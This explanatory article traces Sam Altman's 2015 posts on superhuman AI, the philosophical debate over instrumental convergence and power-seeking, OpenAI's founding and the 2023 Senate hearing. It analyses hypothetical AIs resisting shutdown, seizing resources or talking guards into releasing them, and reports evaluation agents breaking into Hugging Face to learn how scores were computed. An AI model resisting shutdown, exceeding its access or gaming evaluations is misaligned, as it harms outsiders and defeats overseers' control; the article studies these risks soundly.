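# Sam Altman's 2015 warning that superhuman AI need not be evil "to kill us all"

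## What Altman wrote in February 2015

In February 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, wrote on his personal blog that superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) need not be "the inherently evil sci-fi version to kill us all." SMI was his term for AI that surpasses human intelligence, which other writers call superintelligence. Altman meant that a machine could kill everyone without being evil, and he went on to call this the more probable way for it to happen. A reader who sees the quotation without "to kill us all" will probably think he was reassuring people that the machines in films are fiction and real ones may turn out fine.

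The sentence comes from the first of two posts. A dataset of Altman's blog on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, dates part 1 to 25 February 2015 and part 2 to 2 March, four days later than the "tomorrow" Altman had promised. Press coverage fits these dates. VentureBeat reported on part 2 the day it went up and placed part 1 in the previous week, and Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) followed on 6 March. OpenAI did not yet exist. Its founders announced it that December, with Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a sceptical blog essay, responded to the news on 17 December.

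Altman had not planned to write part 1, which contains his best-known sentence on AI risk. He wanted to publish a post about regulation, but the people who read his draft made him realise that he first had to explain why anyone should be afraid.

### The setting

The subject had entered public discussion over the previous half-year. In July 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how superhuman AI might arise and why people would find it hard to control. Bostrom argued that almost any final goal would lead a capable machine to adopt certain instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or surviving, because they help it achieve its other goals. Altman recommended the book in *Machine intelligence, part 1* as "the best thing I've seen on this topic", directly after the passage about machines that do not care.

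In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its signatories wrote that AI had huge potential benefits and asked for research on how to avoid "potential pitfalls". CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, reported that over 70 scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January. They included Bostrom, Musk, Stephen Hawking and the three founders of DeepMind. Four days later Musk promised $10 million for the kind of research the letter called for, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons.

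Altman was a good deal blunter than the letter. He headed part 1, in capitals, "Why you should fear machine intelligence".

In *The Software Revolution*, a post that the Hugging Face dataset dates to 16 February, Altman named AI and synthetic biology as two of the biggest risks he saw, but he worried mostly about who would hold the power. He thought a few hundred people with laptops in an office building might be enough to develop an AI that could end human life, and he hoped that good actors could keep a technological edge over bad ones. Nine days later, his main concern was the danger from the machine itself.

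### The passage in part 1

In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman called the development of superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wrote that the machine would not have to be evil to kill everyone. In what he called "a more probable scenario", it "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out while pursuing another goal. This is the argument from indifference. Altman was comparing this scenario with the evil machine of fiction, but he gave no figure for the probability of either.

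He gave two reasons why a machine without malice might kill everyone. Most goals, if one thinks about them long enough, could make use of resources that people are currently using, and certain goals, such as self-preservation, "could clearly benefit from no humans". He compared this to people washing their hands because they don't want bacteria and viruses to interfere with their plans, without wishing the germs any harm.

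Altman's comparison to hand-washing fits only one of these two ways a machine could kill people. A machine that covered the world's farmland with its own equipment would kill people as a by-product, without having to consider them at all. A machine that got rid of people because they might switch it off would be killing them on purpose, just as someone washing their hands fully intends to remove the germs but has no feelings about it. So "doesn't care", as Altman used it, rules out only hatred and leaves room for deliberate killing.

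Altman used the term "fitness function" for whatever a program is built to optimize. He thought someone would probably, sooner or later, give a program the fitness function of surviving and reproducing. Even if nobody did, survival would be "a useful subgoal" of many other fitness functions. Bostrom calls this kind of subgoal an instrumental goal. Altman also recalled learning, as a student in Stanford's AI lab, that programs often achieve their fitness function in ways nobody predicted. He gave no example, but the point matters to his argument because a program with a harmless-looking objective may still achieve it in a harmful way that its makers never thought to forbid.

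The next paragraphs are darker and more speculative. If humans stop being the fittest species, Altman wrote, "we may go away", and in some sense that would be evolution working as designed. He felt people should fight it anyway, but wrote that surviving the development of SMI "may not be possible". He then turned to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why no one has found signs of other civilisations in so large a universe. One of his four favourite explanations was that biological intelligence always ends up creating machine intelligence, which wipes it out and then "for some reason" makes itself undetectable. Altman did not explain why the machine would hide, though one seeking everyone's resources ought to be easy to notice.

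### What he hedged

In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman judged other threats "more certain to happen" than SMI, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high mortality rate. He still ranked SMI above the virus because a virus would be unlikely to kill every human. His ranking depends much more on how bad the worst case would be than on how likely it is. He also noted that people already feared most of the other big threats.

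In part 1, Altman wrote that SMI was "probably still somewhat far away", especially if it had to build killer robots with no human help. In part 2, he wrote that it was "probably still decades away", but said it was difficult to have strong opinions about whether it would take ten years or a hundred.

His main reason was recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems helps to build a better one. He argued that human-written programs and computing power were already improving exponentially, and that self-improving software would add a second exponential. He wrote that progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", or might be so gradual that people would barely notice.

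He found evidence on both sides. Computing had gone from Pong to convincing virtual reality in forty years, but researchers had made little progress in that time on what seemed really hard, such as learning and creativity. Much of the apparent success came from basic search backed by a lot of computing power. Still, he thought human intelligence might itself be a small number of algorithms running on a lot of computing power. If so, "we could be one algorithm away", though he conceded that researchers could also be completely off track.

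In a footnote to *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman suggested how readers could make their own estimate of when computers will have the memory and speed to simulate a human brain. He proposed assuming 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, with the average neuron firing five times a second. Multiplying synapses by firing rate gives about 500 trillion signals a second. He also considered algorithms, and wrote that neural networks and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) had both done better than he expected. He saw unsupervised learning, where a program learns from unlabelled data, as the weak point and thought it was probably critical. Large language models were later trained on this kind of data.

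Altman closed part 1 by calling it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to agree that SMI would be very dangerous but believe that it will never come or is "definitely very far off". He had just said himself that SMI was probably somewhat far away, but he objected to being certain of that and to treating a guess about timing as a reason to do nothing.

### The proposals in part 2

Part 2 is about what governments should do. Altman, who said he generally thought technology over-regulated, wanted the United States and every other country to regulate the development of SMI. In America this would take a new agency, because the government had "broken all trust with the tech community" in the previous couple of years. Dataconomy took this as a reference to accusations against US intelligence. Altman set out five things that regulation should do:

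1. Monitor progress. Regulators would look anywhere in the world for groups that seemed to be training a significant machine intelligence or getting help from one. Companies working on SMI would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to disclose how they did it.
2. Require safeguards during development. Past a certain checkpoint, developers might have to work on computers with no network connection, submit parts of their code to third-party review, and have a human step in before self-improving software could move on to each new iteration.
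3. Set operating rules for the first SMI. It must cause humanity no direct or indirect harm, it should detect other SMIs under development but do nothing about them, and it should otherwise have no effect on the world.
4. Fund research and development at groups that comply, especially those doing safety research.
5. Work out a longer-term framework for living with SMI. The most optimistic version he could think of was some kind of merger between humans and machines.

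The operating rules are the closest Altman came to answering his own argument from part 1. A ban on indirect harm would cover a machine that destroys people while pursuing another goal. A machine forbidden to affect the world could not take anyone's resources, though it is hard to see what it would be good for. Altman admitted that nobody knew how to implement any of these rules. He also had little faith in the development safeguards. They might catch accidental errors, but "humans will always be the weak link in the strategy", and he pointed to the AI-in-a-box thought experiments, in which a confined AI tries to talk its human guard into letting it out.

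In part 2, Altman wrote that the first serious dangers would probably "involve humans and SMI working together". He wanted rules for malevolent people who might use machine intelligence against financial markets or air traffic control, as well as for the "accident" case, in which someone develops SMI and it then acts unpredictably. He thought an indifferent machine, which falls under the accident case, was the more probable route to extinction, but he did not expect it to be the first serious danger.

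Enforcement would depend largely on developers' need for money, since most venture firms and large technology companies do not want to break major laws. Altman thought SMI was more likely to come from a well-funded group of very smart people, with US companies involved in some way, than from a loner in a garage. He thought a little regulation was unlikely to cancel the American head start, though some feared it would simply send the work abroad. He still wanted the rules to cause "minimal drag on innovation". He expected commentators to find the whole plan too vague, and he conceded that it was.

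Altman thought SMI could also solve many of humanity's serious problems, or help people upload themselves and live forever in computers. But a good outcome was, in his opinion, "not the default case", a phrase he wrote five days after the line about evil.

The early press coverage was about regulation. VentureBeat and Dataconomy both grouped Altman with Musk and Bill Gates, who had recently voiced similar worries, and neither quoted the line about the evil sci-fi version. On 3 March Altman posted a list of confident predictions about technology that had turned out wrong, including Lord Kelvin's supposed view that X-rays were a hoax. Altman ended the list with a 2015 entry attributed to "many otherwise smart people": "Superhuman machine intelligence is prima facie ridiculous."

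### Draft readers and vocabulary

At the end of part 2, Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts of both posts: Dario Amodei ("especially Dario"), Holden Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser, Patrick Collison, Paul Buchheit, Geoff Ralston and Matt Bush. Several already had a professional interest in the question. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt*, notes from that March and April, lists Amodei as a research scientist at Baidu's Silicon Valley AI lab and a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose managing director was Karnofsky. Muehlhauser was one of the safety researchers whom CSER named as signatories of the January letter. Altman had clearly tried out his argument on people who knew the field, though his thanks don't show that they agreed with his conclusions. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, now one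 of OpenAI's main rivals.

Two terms common in the later debate, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and alignment, appear in neither post. AGI usually means AI that can do about as wide a range of intellectual work as a person. In *Three Observations*, a February 2025 post, Altman called it "a weakly defined term" and took it to mean, roughly, a system that can handle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. SMI is a more demanding standard because it must surpass people. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published that June, Altman defined it more ambitiously, as a robust guarantee that AI systems will act towards what people collectively "really want over the long-term". The indifferent machine he described in 2015 would not be aligned under either definition.

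## Could an AI that does not care about people destroy them?

Altman needed only four sentences for the argument from indifference in *Machine intelligence, part 1*. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. Someone builds a system far more capable than people.
2. The system pursues a goal that gives human welfare no weight.
3. Resources and survival are useful for that goal, as they are for most goals.
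4. People are using those resources, or could get in the way.
5. Nothing can stop the system.

Altman stated that resources and survival are useful for most goals, and that people use those resources and could get in the way. He also found it "extremely hard to believe" that superhuman machine intelligence wasn't very likely to arrive at some point. He asserted that the machine probably wouldn't care about people, but didn't explain why its makers would fail to make it care. The closest he came to explaining why nobody could stop it was his remark that "things could get out of control very quickly" once software improves itself.

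His wording also leaves open whether a machine that "could make use of" people's resources would take them, and most of the philosophical dispute is about that question.

### Where the argument came from

The argument was at least seven years old when Altman used it. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference volume in February 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that AI systems with harmless goals will not necessarily be harmless. In a talk on the paper that March, later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he described a robot that plays chess. It can't play if it is switched off, so it will try to prevent that. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and to take resources, because space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal. Unless its designers are very careful, he said, it will behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

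Omohundro expected such single-mindedness because of an argument from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste energy. Omohundro thought a self-improving system would find and remove such inconsistencies in itself until it acted as if it were maximizing a single measure of value, which economists call a utility function.

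Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, gave the idea its best-known wording in a 2008 book chapter. The AI neither hates you nor loves you, he wrote, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He was describing a machine that could already rearrange the matter of the solar system, and he assumed that nothing could stop it. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) printed a later version of the argument and answered it point by point. In that version, Yudkowsky wrote that a machine that could turn people into paperclips would end up with fewer paperclips if it left them alive. Caplan agreed at least that AIs are not "automatically nice".

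Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned these ideas into two theses. One, the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. This makes an indifferent superintelligence possible but not necessarily likely. As a reason to expect one, Bostrom added that a machine that values only calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare.

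In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom repeated his instrumental convergence thesis, that some instrumental goals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed survival, gathering resources, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking and better technology. Even a modest goal could lead to unlimited demand for resources. A machine that has to make 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources after making them, to check repeatedly that there are 32. Bostrom noted that people "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources", which correspond to the two ways Altman's post described AI killing people.

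Bostrom wrote that gathering more resources may not be worthwhile for agents that have no easy way to do it, or that have rivals as powerful as themselves. Summaries of his work sometimes leave out this qualification.

### The machines in films

Bostrom began his paper by warning against attributing human motives to machines, using an illustration from Yudkowsky. Old science fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently assumed that a giant insect would find a woman attractive. Imagining a computer that hates humanity may be the same kind of mistake, since people evolved to feel hatred and computers did not.

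This is the usual reason for telling people to forget *The Terminator*. But some writers think the comparison is apt, because Skynet, the films' military computer network, can be read as defending itself. In the 1984 film it comes to see all people as a threat. In the 1991 sequel it attacks after its frightened operators try to switch it off. Omohundro's chess robot would also have had a motive to stop people from switching it off.

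On this reading Skynet isn't "inherently evil", and Altman picked a poor contrast if he had it in mind. His claim still holds, because it requires only that a machine can be deadly without malice. The films are more misleading about the balance of power. They show Skynet fighting a long war that human soldiers have a chance of winning, which wouldn't happen if nothing could stop the system.

### From "useful" to "would be done"

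In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that resources might be valuable for a superintelligence to have, but denies that pursuing them would therefore be rational. Being a billionaire might help Gallow in many ways, but Gallow isn't likely to try to become one, because the money isn't worth the time it would take and the attempt could fail. Or suppose a superintelligence's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to enhance its mind or repurpose your atoms would only delay the milk.

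Gallow then tested the thesis with decision theory. Suppose nobody knows what a superintelligent agent wants, so its desires are in effect a random draw from all possible desires. It always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Gallow proved that in any one-off choice between two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either.

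Three biases appear when there are more options or a series of choices:

- **Less left to chance.** If the random desires follow a bell curve, the agent is more likely to choose an option with a predictable result. The relevant quantity is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. It is 1 for a certain outcome and 1/2 for four equally likely ones. An option that mixes many outcomes will usually have a middling value, so it is less likely to be the best on offer.
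- **Unchanged desires.** In many decisions the agent is more likely to keep its present desires, since an agent with new ones may choose something it doesn't now want.
- **More choices later.** Suppose an agent sees five prizes, one a day, and can take today's or wait. If nothing favours one prize over another, the first is the best only one time in five, so the agent will wait four times in five.

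Gallow gives a counterexample to the idea that the last of these amounts to a drive to survive. An agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and get the same choice again if it lives. An agent biased towards having more choices may well play roulette. Gallow concludes that keeping one's goals is the only item on Bostrom's list that holds up, and Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require even that. In comments on a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow wrote that more plans involve seeking power but that these plans are also less predictable, and had "no idea" which bias would be stronger.

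In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney defends part of the thesis. Tarsney defines power as the range of outcomes, and probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose an option that adds to this range and takes nothing away. If the option widens the range in every direction, as more money or computing power might roughly do, the agent will choose it with probability 1. Survival usually counts as a gain in power because a living agent can always do nothing and get the same result as if it were dead.

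Much of the disagreement comes from what the two philosophers assume an agent can care about. Gallow's agent may have preferences about the choice itself, so it might dislike interrupting its calculation of pi to deal with humanity. Tarsney's agent cares only about final outcomes, and more than one route can lead to the same outcome. Tarsney admits that an aversion to seeking power would weaken the strongest result, but suspects that an agent with unknown preferences is just as likely to want power for its own sake.

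Most real choices also involve giving up some options to gain others, and Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank the alternatives in every such choice and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes and have two options. The first lets it rule out the outcome it likes least, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of its favourite to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. Which it chooses depends on its goals. An agent that finds one outcome terrible and the others equally good will choose the first option, while an agent that values only one outcome will choose the second, since 1/2 is better than 1/3.

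The thesis predicts much more if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney expects that chance to tempt most agents unless trying would badly set back their goals or they are already doing very well. In a world of many competing powers, knowing that power is useful may tell us little about what an agent will do. So Altman's missing premise, that nothing can stop the machine, affects whether it would try to take power as well as whether it would succeed, because a machine that people could easily stop would often have good reason not to try.

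Gallow stresses that a choice can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. Tarsney answers that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random, or that one agent's power always comes at another's expense.

### How much indifference the argument needs

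David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks defenders of the argument have to show much more, namely that many intelligent agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because Thorstad also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

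This is a good point about people, but Altman's machine by definition doesn't value people's welfare. Without such scruples, only the trouble and the risk of getting caught count against robbing the bank. The example therefore challenges the premise of indifference more than the step from "useful" to "would be done". Thorstad also challenges that premise directly. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would have to fear it. To be a danger to humanity, it would have to care so little about people that gains elsewhere would outweigh losing them.

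Thorstad also objects to proofs that count an agent's options. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in certain simple model worlds, most ways of assigning rewards favour keeping options open. A switched-off machine has no options left, so most agents would avoid being switched off. Thorstad replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. By the same reasoning, most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there. Either dangerous machines are easy to make harmless, or counting states is a poor guide to what a clever agent will do. The second seems much more plausible, and it doesn't weaken the informal argument that a robot that wants to play chess would avoid shutdown because it can't play while it is off.

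### What it would cost to spare the Earth

Suppose a machine does have the power to take whatever it likes. It might still leave the Earth alone if that were cheap enough. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius of about 6,400 kilometres, 150 million kilometres away. The share of sunlight that falls on it is the area of this disc divided by the area of a sphere with that larger radius:

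πr² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The Earth receives 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. A machine that collected the rest and left the Earth its sunlight would forgo, each year, as much energy as the Sun emits in about a seventieth of a second. The same share of a $100 billion fortune is $45.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argues that even slight concern for people might be enough to save them, because sparing them would take so little of a superhuman AI's resources. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares reply that an indifferent agent won't necessarily give something up just because it would lose little. Billionaires don't give $45 to everyone who wants it, although they would hardly notice the loss.

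They are talking about different agents, and both can be right. Suppose a machine values energy in proportion to the amount, and would give up a fraction *w* of the Sun's output to keep people alive. If it only had to give up the sunlight that reaches Earth, about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, it would spare them whenever *w* was greater than that. If *w* is zero, it won't give up any energy to spare them. A *w* of one billionth would be enough to save them, so the argument holds only if the machine is almost totally indifferent to people.

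The machine might also want to remove people because they could switch it off or build a rival, even if it had no use for their share of the Sun's energy. The calculation assumes that the machine can already collect energy throughout the solar system. Before then, the Earth would be nearly everything it had, and sparing the Earth would mean giving up most of its resources. And a machine with very slight concern for people might keep only a few of them alive, which would prevent extinction but could still leave most people dead. Christiano's argument is a good reason to doubt that a powerful AI would necessarily kill everyone, but it doesn't show that people would be safe.

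### Do today's models fit the picture?

Altman was writing about programs with a fitness function. Instead of writing one goal by hand, developers of today's language models train a model to predict enormous amounts of human text, then use feedback to shape its behavior. That text is full of human concerns, so one can't assume that the model will give no weight to people's interests.

Thorstad makes this case with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best, whether it would do this. It answered that it wouldn't, because the aim was to save lives and end suffering. Older examples of misdirected goals mostly involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys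 and ignore the chests the keys were meant to open.

The answer is some evidence against the old fear that a machine will take a badly worded instruction literally, but much weaker evidence that the machine cares about people. A model can predict what people want to hear, and a monstrous answer in a chat window would not further any goal it might have. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for a system that understands human values perfectly but has different ones.

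Anthropic's research is mixed on whether training can make a model care reliably. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. When the researchers trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its score improved but its results on separate audits didn't.

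Jack Lindsey (December 2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training carry over much better than others, since Lindsey was describing how such efforts often turn out. Lindsey's judgement matters more for the argument from indifference, because that argument turns on how a model would behave if it could actually take power, and nobody can safely rehearse that situation. Total indifference is no longer the natural assumption about a trained model, but developers can't yet count on a model's concern for people holding up in that situation.

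In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. The independent evaluator METR found that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation calculated its scores (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). The agents harmed an outsider while pursuing another goal, and malice isn't needed to explain why. The incident is weak evidence about extinction, because humans had the power to stop these agents, and an agent that gives too little weight to a company's security may still give great weight to human lives.

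## From the post to the Senate hearing, 2015 to 2023

Three months after calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, Altman proposed a project to build powerful AI. On 25 May 2015 he emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn what they might at a successful start-up. He added that they would obviously comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation." Both messages became public through Musk's later lawsuit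 against Altman. *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, an issue of the newsletter Internal Tech Emails, reprints them.

Altman made another much-quoted remark about AI soon afterwards, at a conference held by Airbnb. Weinberger (2015), in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm...*, quoted him as saying that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and that until then "there'll be great companies". This remark was a forecast and gave no mechanism, unlike the February post, which ranked SMI above other threats and explained how it might kill everyone without saying how likely that was. At the conference, Altman also said that if he were President Obama he might commit $100 billion to research on AI safety. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, repeated the remark on 6 June, so Altman made it less than two weeks after first writing to Musk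 about the project.

On 24 June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan, and Musk agreed to everything in it. The mission would be to create "the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, which seemed to him the safest version of the future. Safety should be "a first-class requirement". The plan also covered a public letter on regulation that the two men had been considering. Altman wanted to hold it back until the lab was under way, and suggested he could then release it with a message that running the lab had made him think about what constraints the world needed.

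The founders announced OpenAI on 11 December. In the founding statement, OpenAI (2015) promised to develop AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", free from any need to make money. Its only warning was that human-level AI could do society unimaginable damage "if built or used incorrectly". That covers both accident and misuse, but it is much milder than "kill us all", and the founders said nothing about machines that don't care about people.

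They also wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) both reproduced this wording. The version now on OpenAI's website carries the original date but omits the word "safely".

### Did founding OpenAI follow from the post?

Altman could found OpenAI without changing his mind about the danger. In part 1 he had found it hard to believe that SMI would never arrive. In part 2 he wrote that what happened with the first SMI would be very important, and that ideal regulation would "speed up the good guys" as well as slow down the bad ones. He never asked anyone to stop. Someone who fears SMI but expects it to arrive anyway has a reason to want a careful group to build it first. This is a simpler explanation than Musk's later claim that Altman feigned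 his concern.

The weak point in Altman's argument is "someone other than Google". A machine indifferent to people would be just as deadly if a nonprofit owned it, so the argument works only if the new lab would be better at making the machine care about people or at keeping it under control. Altman's email gave no reason to think it would be. The three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had signed the January open letter on AI safety. OpenAI's founders could at least say that no shareholders would press them to hurry.

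In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy at the launch, Altman gave another reason. He thought many AIs, which could together restrain the occasional bad actor, would be much safer than a single one "a billion times more powerful than anything else". If that one machine went "off the rails", nothing could counteract it. This answers part of the argument from indifference, which depends on there being a machine that nothing can stop.

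A Slate Star Codex essay argued that the plan would make things worse. It imagines a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral has the advantage because skipping the tests saves time. If Dr. Good also publishes each discovery, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch the machine on, so the timing depends on the most careless person in the world. The essay also argues that having many AIs helps only if people can control them and they improve slowly enough for people to keep up. Altman, Musk and Levy had talked about who would "use" a superhuman machine as though using one would be easy.

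OpenAI's founders soon saw this criticism. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded them an email in which Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, linked to the essay and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". Three weeks earlier Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Sutskever's answer addressed the risk of Dr. Amoral downloading OpenAI's work, but not the risk from the race to build AI.

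The founders thought they were competing with DeepMind. On launch day, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers", and proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The following February, Musk wrote that OpenAI would either hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind".

Seven years later, after OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT, the psychologist and AI researcher Gary Marcus told the Senate that OpenAI was "largely beholden to Microsoft", its main investor. He said the two companies' battle with Google over search engines had forced Google's parent company to rush out products and pay less attention to safety. This is what one would expect if the critics were right about the race. Nobody can know how much later AI would have arrived without OpenAI, but any group that thinks AI is inevitable and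 trusts itself more than its rivals can reason as Altman did. When several groups act on that reasoning, each has less time to be careful.

### "Lights out for all of us"

By January 2023, ChatGPT had made Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, one of the best-known people in technology. In an interview that month, he said the good outcome was so wonderful that talking about it made one sound crazy, and the bad case was "lights out for all of us". Fortune used a version of the phrase in its headline, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says...* (Bove, 2023).

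Altman now had a different cause of disaster in mind than in 2015. According to a transcript by the newsletter Smoking Robot, he was "more worried about an accidental misuse case in the short-term", in which someone gets hold of great power and does terrible damage with it. He said it wasn't as if the AI "wakes up and decides to be evil". His 2015 post had also said that AI need not be evil to be dangerous, but the danger it described was an indifferent machine.

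He also said that "traditional AI safety thinkers" revealed a lot about themselves when they described what AGI would be like. This complaint is odd because Altman had recommended Bostrom's book, and Bostrom had warned against attributing human motives to machines.

Readers on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write, objected to this. In the comments on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, one accused him of "inventing a guy to be mad at". Another agreed that misuse would do more of the harm in the short term, but thought the short term might be quite short, and added that misuse and misalignment can be hard to separate. If someone stole a model from OpenAI and ran it recklessly, the company might call that misuse, but it would be a catastrophe for humanity only because the model itself was misaligned. This is a good point, and it means Altman's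 "accidental misuse" departs less from his 2015 warning than it seems to. In the same interview he said the importance of alignment work was impossible to overstate, which suggests he feared more than careless users.

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, which OpenAI published on 24 February, Altman wrote that AGI would bring serious risks of misuse, drastic accidents and social disruption. He added that a misaligned superintelligence could do the world grievous harm, and so could an autocratic government with a decisive lead in the technology. The indifferent machine of his 2015 post would count as misaligned, but he didn't describe one or repeat his claim that it was the more likely route to extinction.

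In April 2023 Olivia Jimenez copied both of Altman's old posts onto LessWrong, bolding some lines, and was surprised that more people hadn't read them. Jimenez thought they contained some of the clearest explanations of the danger by anyone at a company building AGI, but noted that Altman had written them before OpenAI existed. One commenter saw this as a reason to trust the posts, because Altman did not yet have money or a reputation at stake. Another thought he had recently begun to sound more in favor of speed.

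### The Senate exchange

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, alongside Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer. Hendrix published a rush transcript the same day (*Transcript*, 2023). The chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a clone of his voice reading a speech written by ChatGPT. Speaking for himself, he then said that "perhaps the biggest nightmare" was a new industrial revolution in which huge numbers of people would lose their jobs.

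Blumenthal returned to the subject of jobs when he questioned Altman. He quoted Altman as saying that the development of SMI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then added, "You may have had in mind the effect on, on jobs". He said that effect was his own biggest long-term nightmare, and asked what Altman's was and whether Altman shared the concern.

Altman's answer was only about jobs. He expected AI to have a significant effect on employment but thought the jobs of the future would be far better. He said people should think of GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, as "a tool, not a creature", and that they had a great deal of control over it. He also said it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs. He did not name a biggest nightmare or tell Blumenthal that the sentence had been about extinction.

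Blumenthal put the same questions to the other witnesses. Montgomery talked about retraining. Marcus gave his own view of jobs, then said he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear. He added that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is" and that it was relevant to find out.

Blumenthal let Altman respond. This time Altman said his worst fear was that "we, the field, the technology, the industry cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many different ways, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He added that this was why he and his colleagues had started the company, and a big part of why he had come to testify. Blumenthal thanked him and gave the floor to the next senator.

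Blumenthal's reading hardly fits even the sentence he quoted, since unemployment doesn't threaten humanity's continued existence. But that sentence doesn't say what would cause the threat, so he could assume the cause already on his mind. Reading the next sentence of Altman's post would have corrected him, because it compares SMI with an engineered virus, which Altman thought unlikely to kill every human. The passage about a machine that "simply doesn't care about us" comes two paragraphs later. Altman did not discuss jobs in either of his 2015 posts.

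Altman knew all this better than anyone else in the room. His second answer was only loosely consistent with the post, because "significant harm to the world" covers both extinction and a bad recession. A senator who knew of the post only from the hearing would not have learned that Altman had meant human extinction.

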